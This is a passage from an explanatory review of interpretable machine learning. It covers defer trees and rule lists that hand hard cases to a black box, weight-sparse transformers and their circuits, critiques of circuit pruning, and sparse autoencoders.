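Schwartz and colleagues ran the algorithms on 20 public datasets, with 20 values of λ each. PI-Branches ran out of memory on the two largest datasets. The researchers also left three artificial logic puzzles out of the averages, because methods that choose one split at a time are known to fail on puzzles like these, where no single feature is a good predictor of the label. PI-Branches scored 100% on one of the three, compared with about 94% for the other two methods.

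The table shows average accuracy on the remaining 15 datasets. For the first row, the researchers took the most accurate model at or above each coverage level and averaged these models' accuracies. CART-and-convert here uses the Gini index, a common alternative to entropy; the entropy version scored almost the same.

| Coverage | PI-Branches | CART-and-convert | PI-CART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all levels | 85.39% | 84.84% | 85.44% |
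| At least 25% | 86.08% | 85.35% | 85.15% |
| At least 50% | 85.36% | 85.14% | 84.62% |
| At least 75% | 84.13% | 83.93% | 83.01% |

The methods are within 0.60 points of each other in the first row. PI-CART ranks first in that row and last in the others, probably because of how the models were chosen. The first row shows the models with the best test results, which favours a method that happens to produce a model that does well on the test data by chance. The other rows show models chosen on the training data. A third score averages risk + λ × uncoverage over all 20 penalties, so it requires no model selection. CART-and-convert had the best score, by 0.003 over PI-Branches and 0.011 over PI-CART. PI-Branches had the lowest value on the training data, as expected of an exact search, but not on new cases.

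All the methods had the same score on five of the 15 datasets, which pulls the average difference towards zero. In two of these five, only 6% or 7% of cases are positive, and the selected trees classified every case without deferring to the black box. The gaps were much larger on several small datasets, up to 10.9 points, but the best method varied. The largest gap was on a sonar dataset with only 63 test cases from a single split of the data, so 10.9 points is about seven cases.

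The features and the tuning seem to matter more than the algorithm. On a spam-detection dataset of 4,601 emails, CART-and-convert scored 87.5% on the measure in the first row. PI-Branches requires yes-or-no features, so the researchers split every numerical feature at its median for all three methods. In a separate experiment, they kept the numerical features and tuned the trees by cross-validation, and trees of the same kind averaged about 94%. The experiments differ in several ways, so the improvement can't be credited to the features alone, but it is far larger than the half-point difference between the algorithms.

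The second experiment compared trees with the rule lists of Frost and colleagues, who had found lists better at one level of error. Schwartz and colleagues found no clear difference over the whole front. On the four largest datasets, the gap was never more than 0.4 points.

They attribute the similar results to the black boxes' errors being spread fairly evenly. This is plausible, but they did not report α for any real dataset and left estimating it to future work. They did construct a dataset to show that a black box with uneven errors can reverse the result. Half the cases carry a marker, and the black box is always right on those cases and predicts at random on the rest. The marker is independent of the label, so CART's splitting criterion does not favor it. The other features are noisy indicators of a hidden class, and the label matches that class 75% of the time.

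No tree can predict these labels with more than 75% accuracy on its own, and the black box is also 75% accurate overall. A tree that ignores the marker therefore can't exceed 75%, whichever leaves it defers. A tree that splits on the marker can defer to the black box on the half of the data where it is always right, and reach up to 87.5%. Over ten random versions of the dataset, PI-CART and PI-Branches clearly outperformed CART-and-convert. A hospital might face a similar situation if its black box had learned from scans that only some patients receive.

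### Answering 57% of the birds

Schwartz and colleagues also used CART-and-convert to replace the second stage of a concept bottleneck model on CUB. The standard model they compared it with uses a network of about 60,000 parameters to predict the species from 112 concept scores. Their tree uses at most eight yes-or-no questions about the same concepts, which allows up to 256 leaves, enough for the 200 species. When the tree defers, a separate network predicts the species directly from the image.

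The tree matched the standard model's accuracy while classifying 57% of the photographs itself. It identified one bird as a green kingfisher after a short series of questions about its colours and bill. The first four answers were the same for a belted kingfisher, but its grey back led to another branch, where the tree deferred to the black box. The black box named the species correctly. A reader can see which features led to the deferral but not why the black box chose "belted kingfisher".

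The comparison favours the tree in one respect, because the standard model had no black box to defer to. If the standard model could also hand over the hardest 43% of its photographs, it would probably be more accurate too. The deferral is in effect a side channel that takes over the prediction completely for some birds. Correcting a concept for one of those birds changes the prediction only if it moves the bird to a different leaf.

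Even for the 57%, the explanation starts from concepts that a black box predicts, as in any concept bottleneck model. Schwartz and colleagues acknowledge that a path through the tree can describe the bird incorrectly even when it leads to the right species. If every image of a species was given the same concept labels, the network may also have predicted the grey back from the species.

### Which cases stay unexplained

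Coverage counts every case equally, but the deferred ones are usually the hardest. Heile, Seltzer and colleagues (2026), in *Multistage Defer Trees for Hybrid Interpretability*, measured the errors separately for a single tree that defers to XGBoost:

| Dataset | Error on cases the tree answered | Error on cases it deferred |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing websites | 0.7% | 11.8% |
| Bike rentals | 1.6% | 14.9% |
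| Wine quality | 4.7% | 19.5% |
| Rearrest (COMPAS) | 31.6% | 36.2% |

If the tree deferred a fifth of the websites in the first row to the black box, about 80% of the system's errors would be among them. Most wrong predictions would therefore lack an explanation, although people are most likely to need one when a prediction is wrong.

The value of an explanation can also depend on the decision. Suppose a bank's tree approves 800 of 1,000 applicants and defers the other 200 to a black box, which refuses them all. Coverage is 80%, but none of the refused applicants gets a reason. Frost and colleagues note that their method can be restricted to rules for unfavourable decisions, and that hybrid models may be unsuitable where regulators require an explanation for everyone. Reporting coverage separately for refusals would reveal the problem, because the bank's figure would be 0%.

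Coverage also doesn't measure how long the explanations are, so Frost and colleagues measure the number of rules and their complexity separately. Their lists covered 69% of cases on average over 13 datasets and lost only 0.2 points of accuracy, but the list for one credit dataset had 28 rules. An applicant who matched the last rule would need to know that the previous 27 didn't apply.

Heile and colleagues put tree size into the objective, which adds a price for each split to the errors and the deferrals. Their model is a chain of small trees. Each tree answers the cases it can and passes the rest to the next, and the last tree defers to XGBoost. They allowed at most 25% of cases to reach XGBoost:

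| Dataset | Single tree | Chain of trees | XGBoost alone | Cases the chain deferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone | 63.1% | 63.3% | 63.2% | 0% |
| Phishing websites | 95.3% | 97.3% | 97.3% | 19% |
| Californian house prices | 88.9% | 91.0% | 91.0% | 21% |
| "rl" benchmark | 76.1% | 79.7% | 82.8% | 14% |

On the abalone data, which are very noisy, deferring to the black box did not improve accuracy, as expected from Rudin's argument. Rudin and her co-authors accept in the paper that on less noisy data a gap often remains between single trees and ensembles. The chains had to defer up to about 40% of cases to come within two points of XGBoost on all 25 datasets. With up to 50% deferred, they could come that close using an average of at most 7.5 yes-or-no tests per case, few enough for a person to check one prediction by hand.

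## Language models with mostly zero weights

Researchers at OpenAI tried to make the black box itself easier to read, rather than limit how many cases reach it, as a tree that defers does. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models with most of their internal connections missing. They then plotted how well each model predicts text against how many connections it needs for simple tasks.

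### Weights, circuits and pretraining loss

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. Most language models today are transformers, which keep a list of numbers for each token and update it through a series of layers. Each position in the list is called a residual channel. Attention layers copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and the layers between them, called MLPs, process each token separately with units called neurons.

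A weight is a number that sets how strongly one value in the network affects another, such as how much a residual channel raises or lowers a neuron's output. If the weight is zero, the two have no connection. In an ordinary (dense) transformer, almost no weight is zero, so each neuron takes input from nearly every residual channel. A circuit is a set of units and connections within the network that can do a particular task on its own.

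Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text of the kind it learned from. For one token, the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 90% gives a loss of 0.11, and 50% gives 0.69. Gao and colleagues measure capability by the average loss over Python code, where lower is better.

### Keeping only the largest weights

Training changes all the weights slightly at each step. After every step, Gao and colleagues keep the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and set the rest to zero. If a matrix held 0.9, −0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and could keep two weights, it would become 0.9, −0.7, 0 and 0. A zeroed weight can return if later steps make it large enough. Training starts with every weight in use and gradually lowers the share that can be nonzero, usually over the first half of the run. In the sparsest models,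 about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

The idea is that a neuron with few connections has to be simple. Researchers suspect that dense models store more concepts than they have neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons, a phenomenon called superposition. Limiting the number of connections should discourage this spreading.

These models have one dense part, a table that scores every pair of consecutive tokens. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, the table has about 4.2 million entries. It records which tokens usually follow which, so the sparse weights don't have to, and a person can look up any entry directly.

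### From 20 tasks to one number

Gao and colleagues calculate a model's interpretability score as follows:

1. They write 20 simple tasks about Python code, each with two possible next tokens. One asks whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. Another asks whether a variable holds a set or a string, which determines whether ".add" or "+=" comes next.
2. For each task, they attach an on-off switch to every node. A node is a neuron, a channel inside an attention layer, or a place where a layer reads or writes one residual channel.
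3. Switching a node off fixes its value at its average over the pretraining text, so that it can't carry information about the case at hand. This is mean ablation.
4. A program searches for the switch settings that minimize the loss on the task plus a penalty for each remaining node, which is the weighted-sum method again. It then adjusts the number of nodes until the task loss is 0.15. At that loss, the right token has a typical probability of about 86%.
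5. They count the edges, which are the nonzero weights between the remaining nodes, and take the geometric mean over the 20 tasks.

The geometric mean of 10 and 1,000 edges is 100, while the ordinary average is 505. Using the geometric mean therefore keeps one huge circuit from dominating the score, but it can also partly hide that circuit. Halving a circuit from 10,000 edges to 5,000 improves the score exactly as much as halving one from 10 to 5, even though the larger circuit is unreadable at either size.

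### A circuit that closes strings

The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first MLP layer, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. A second neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where it raises the probability of the matching mark.

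OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes these connections as sufficient and necessary, because the circuit still works when the rest of the model is removed and the model fails without it. The circuit's two neurons and two attention channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and this task uses 9 of them. The other 32 may matter for other tasks, and only some of the nodes keep exactly the same meaning across the full range of Python code.

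Gao and colleagues interpreted three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. The second circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the text so far and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough. The mechanism suggested that a long list would dilute the average and cause the model to close a nested list with only one bracket. Both the full model and dense models of similar capability made this error. Correctly predicting the whole model's behavior is better evidence of understanding a circuit than a low edge count.

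### The capability-interpretability front

When Gao and colleagues made a model of fixed size sparser, its circuits became smaller and its pretraining loss rose. When they made the model wider but kept the number of nonzero weights the same, both circuit size and loss fell. A wider model has more possible places for the same number of connections, and each neuron has fewer connections. The larger models therefore dominate the smaller ones on these two measures. Longer training lowered the pretraining loss but generally made the circuits larger.

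The direction of the trade-off depends on how interpretability is measured. Gao and colleagues also tested whether every node in a circuit could take just two values, on and off, without much harm to performance on the task. Such a node is easier to explain because the reader can ignore how strongly it is active. The results were noisy, but at a fixed model size, models with more nonzero weights generally did better on this test. These denser models also have a lower pretraining loss, so they would tend to dominate the sparser ones if this test were the measure of interpretability.

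Gao and colleagues acknowledge that small circuits don't capture everything people mean by interpretability. They didn't test whether readers understand a model better when its circuits have fewer edges.

### What the factor of 16 compares

Gao and colleagues also compared a sparse model with a dense one of similar pretraining loss. At any given task loss, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller. Matching the pretraining loss is sensible, since a weaker model might have simpler circuits merely because it does less.

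They did not match the models on compute, the amount of calculation each requires. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of similar capability. This is mainly because graphics chips do most of their arithmetic in units designed to process whole blocks of numbers, zeros included. On the H100, a common AI chip, these units can perform about 989 trillion operations a second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. A program can multiply by all the zeros on the fast units or skip them on the slower ones, and skipping is faster only when fewer than about 1% of the weights are nonzero.

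In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao calls this a "terrible cost" of a method whose advantage is guaranteeing few interactions between units. The front does not account for compute. A dense model with 100 times as much compute would predict text far better, so at equal compute a user would give up much more capability for small circuits than the plot suggests. Widening the models also takes more compute, since doubling the width roughly quadruples the number of entries in each matrix. If compute were a third objective, many of the smaller models could return to the front because they use less of it.

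The counting method probably also favours the sparse model. The pruning program removes nodes, but the main score is the number of edges. If 20 residual channels and 20 neurons remain in a dense model's circuit, there are 400 edges between them, even if most of the weights are tiny, whereas in a sparse model most of those pairs aren't connected. A program that also removed unimportant edges might shrink the dense circuits considerably, and Gao and colleagues agree that pruning edges directly would be better.

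The choice of nodes raises a similar problem. In a dense transformer, an engineer can mix the residual channels and adjust the weights to compensate without changing any prediction, so the number of channels in a dense circuit is partly arbitrary. Neurons are a more natural unit. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues find that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as the features that researchers extract with special tools. Dense models might look less tangled if the score counted only neurons.

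The tasks are another limitation, because the researchers wrote all 20 themselves and made them simple and unambiguous. The training data were also unusually easy, since other OpenAI models generated the Python code and some of it consisted of especially repetitive idioms. The factor of 16 is an average over these tasks and may not hold for harder ones.

Finally, a measured circuit size is only the smallest that a search has found. A smaller circuit may exist, just as a smaller tree may exist than the one found by Breiman's CART. Gao and colleagues retuned their pruning program for each combination of model and task, using 256 trial runs each time. A simpler method, which ranks nodes by their estimated effect on the task, found much larger circuits at every level of task loss.

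### Small circuits that the model doesn't use

A search for small circuits can also find ones that perform a task differently from the full model. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained two-layer models on simple stories and repeated the main comparison of circuit sizes in sparse and dense models. On two of three tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one. On the third, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller.

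Drori then gave the pruning program a nonsense task. The real task was to continue sentences such as "when leo ran to the beach" with "he" or "she". In the nonsense version, the right answer was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, a rule the model had no reason to learn. The program still found a circuit that was right more than 95% of the time, with about 30 nodes compared with about 10 for the real task. The program evidently built a new mechanism by choosing which parts of the network to delete. The linear concept models that classified photographs with words from Roman law failed a similar test.

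Other circuits did the task using a different rule from the full model. One sparse model had to complete sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where the pronoun refers to the first name. Drori pruned it using only sentences with one male and one female name. A circuit can complete these by choosing the pronoun that matches the first name's gender or the one that doesn't match the second's. When both names had the same gender, the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81%, so it must mostly have used the first rule. Of 100 pruning runs with different random starts, 77 reached the target loss, and many of the resulting circuits used the second rule.

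One cause is that the model rescales its numbers to a standard size before making a prediction. After pruning, few contributions remain, so rescaling magnifies them, and a node that barely mattered in the full model can determine the prediction. When Drori fixed the scale at its value in the full model, the circuits became much larger.

The problem may be less severe in OpenAI's experiments than these results suggest. Drori set deleted nodes to zero instead of their average because this usually gave smaller circuits, but later suspected that averages would have been more faithful. With averages, though, the pronoun task needed about 100 nodes. Gao and colleagues found that deleting a circuit's nodes from the full model ruined its performance. This shows that the nodes matter, but not that they play the same role before and after pruning. They also say that their circuits don't fully pass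 causal scrubbing, a stricter test that replaces a node's value with values from other inputs.

Drori concludes that researchers shouldn't simply try to improve the front of circuit size and task loss, because this rewards explanations that are neat but wrong. He criticizes the pruning, not sparse training. Nobody has yet shown whether sparse models keep their advantage when the pruning has to find circuits that the full model uses.

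### Can a single weight be explained?

One way to avoid pruning is to study the weights one at a time. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (July 2026), Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested whether a short rule can describe when a weight matters. They set one weight to zero, found the tokens whose predictions changed most, and asked a language model to write rules that pick out such tokens. For one weight in OpenAI's model, the rule was that the current token is "import" or "from".

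Each rule's score combines two quantities, recovery and inverse, which are both shares of the increase in loss caused by removing a weight. Recovery is the share that disappears when the weight is restored only where the rule applies. Inverse is the share that disappears when the weight is restored everywhere else. For example, suppose a rule covers the tokens "import" and "from", and removing the weight raises the loss by 0.0010. If restoring the weight at those tokens leaves an increase of 0.0001, recovery is 90%. If restoring it everywhere else leaves 0.00095, inverse is 5%. The score is the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse, here 90%. A weight counts as interpretable if its best rule scores at least 75% and applies to no more than half of all tokens.

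The table shows the share of sampled nonzero MLP weights that passed. The last column requires a rule to hold up reliably over ten samples of new text:

| Model | Text used to write the rule | New text | Ten samples of new text |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

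(The paper's abstract gives a range of 12% to 31%, which doesn't match any of these columns.)

Drori's two models learned from the same stories, so their rates, 9.6% and 1.5%, are the fairest to compare. The difference supports the claim that sparse training makes the parts of a model easier to describe. The absolute rates are less certain, because using a different language model to write the rules changed the rates by up to about 30 percentage points, although the order of the four models stayed the same. The rules also use only a token and its close neighbours, so they can't describe, for example, a weight that matters anywhere inside a quotation.

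Even so, about 85% of the nonzero weights in the most readable model had no reliable rule for when they matter. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out that most parameters are interpretable if we include the zeros, which do nothing. But by that count, adding zeros would make a model more interpretable. A rule for when a weight matters also doesn't explain what the weight does when it matters.

### A cheaper kind of sparsity

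Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, limit the number of active neurons instead of the number of connections. Their model has 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer, but only the 8 most active can affect any one token. They measure interpretability by having a language model describe a neuron from passages that activate it, then use the description to guess which of 20 other passages also activate it. Random guessing would be right half the time.

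The sparse model scored 86.6%. A dense model with the same pretraining loss scored 60.5%, so the sparse model isn't easier to describe just because it is weaker. A dense model with the same number of neurons scored 66.7%, so the extra neurons alone don't explain the result. Gao and colleagues' factor of 16 comes only from a comparison of models with the same pretraining loss.

The cost is visible here as well. The sparse model needed eight times as many neurons per layer as the dense model with the same loss. Across 35 models, Korznikov and colleagues found that the loss was roughly

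1.696 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015),

where M is proportional to the number of neurons per layer and K is the number that may be active. Reducing K from 64 to 8 therefore requires about 2.3 times as many neurons to keep the loss the same. This seems far cheaper than sparse weights, but the two methods make different things readable. A neuron with a clear description can still have thousands of connections, and most of the work of explaining a model may lie in those.

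### How far can sparse weights go?

Gao and colleagues do not expect their method to produce a leading model. They could not scale it beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable, and they think networks with scattered zeros will probably never be as efficient as dense ones. They want to build readable models about as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, and search them for mechanisms that larger models might share. Even if this worked, the circuits for complex behaviour could be too large for a person to read.

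In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review published in November, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) similarly judge that the gains in interpretability can be substantial and that the main limitations are unstable training and poor scalability. They also accept the mean-ablation tests as confirmation that the circuits are necessary and sufficient, which seems too generous given Drori's results. Elsewhere they warn that pruning programs of this type are sensitive to chance and to their training settings, as Drori's 100 runs showed.

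OpenAI's researchers have also tried to avoid the inefficiency of sparse models by using one to explain a dense model. They leave the dense model unchanged and train the sparse one along with "bridges", which translate each model's internal numbers into the other's. In one test, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. The dense model then became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single mark. These are early results from two tasks. If the approach works, users could keep the efficient dense model, but the sparse model would be an explanation and would have to be judged by its fidelity to the dense model.

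### Curves for explaining a fixed model

Sparse autoencoders are the best-known tool for explaining a language model that already exists. An autoencoder takes the list of numbers at one point in the model and rebuilds it as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept. Researchers usually plot the average number of active features against how well the rebuilt numbers work in place of the originals. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, define one version of the second measure, loss recovered, as

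(H* − H₀) / (H_orig − H₀),

where H_orig is the language model's normal loss, H* is its loss with the rebuilt numbers, and H₀ is its loss with zeros in their place. If these are 2.5, 2.7 and 10.5, the loss recovered is 7.8/8, or 97.5%. That sounds nearly perfect because replacing everything with zeros is so destructive, but an increase of 0.2 in the loss could separate two models of quite different ability.

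The resulting curve looks like Gao and colleagues' front, but every point on it explains the same language model. An autoencoder with fewer active features gives a less complete explanation without making the language model less capable, whereas a sparser transformer is itself a less capable model. A factor of 16 on one plot therefore can't be compared with a gain on the other.

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs on two fixed language models and scored them on eight measures. They call the curve "necessary but not sufficient" for judging an autoencoder. The Matryoshka design, which learns broad and narrow features together, ranked fifth of the seven on the curve when fewer than 100 features were active. But over the usual range of sparsity, it was best on five of the eight measures, including how well single features matched known concepts.

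An autoencoder can even reach a better point on the curve by making mistakes. Suppose it has one feature for mammals and another for pigs. A text about a pig should activate both, but the autoencoder can let the pig feature also carry the information about mammals and keep the mammal feature off. It then rebuilds the numbers just as well with fewer active features, but its "mammal" feature misses pigs.

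Korznikov and colleagues could test this kind of failure directly because they knew which neurons produced their sparse model's output. They trained an autoencoder on one layer, with the correct dictionary size and number of active features. Its reconstruction error was only 3.8%, yet the average similarity between each true neuron's output and the closest feature was 0.465, where 1 is a perfect match. A transcoder, which learns to predict the layer's output from its input, reached 0.709 with the same number of active features.
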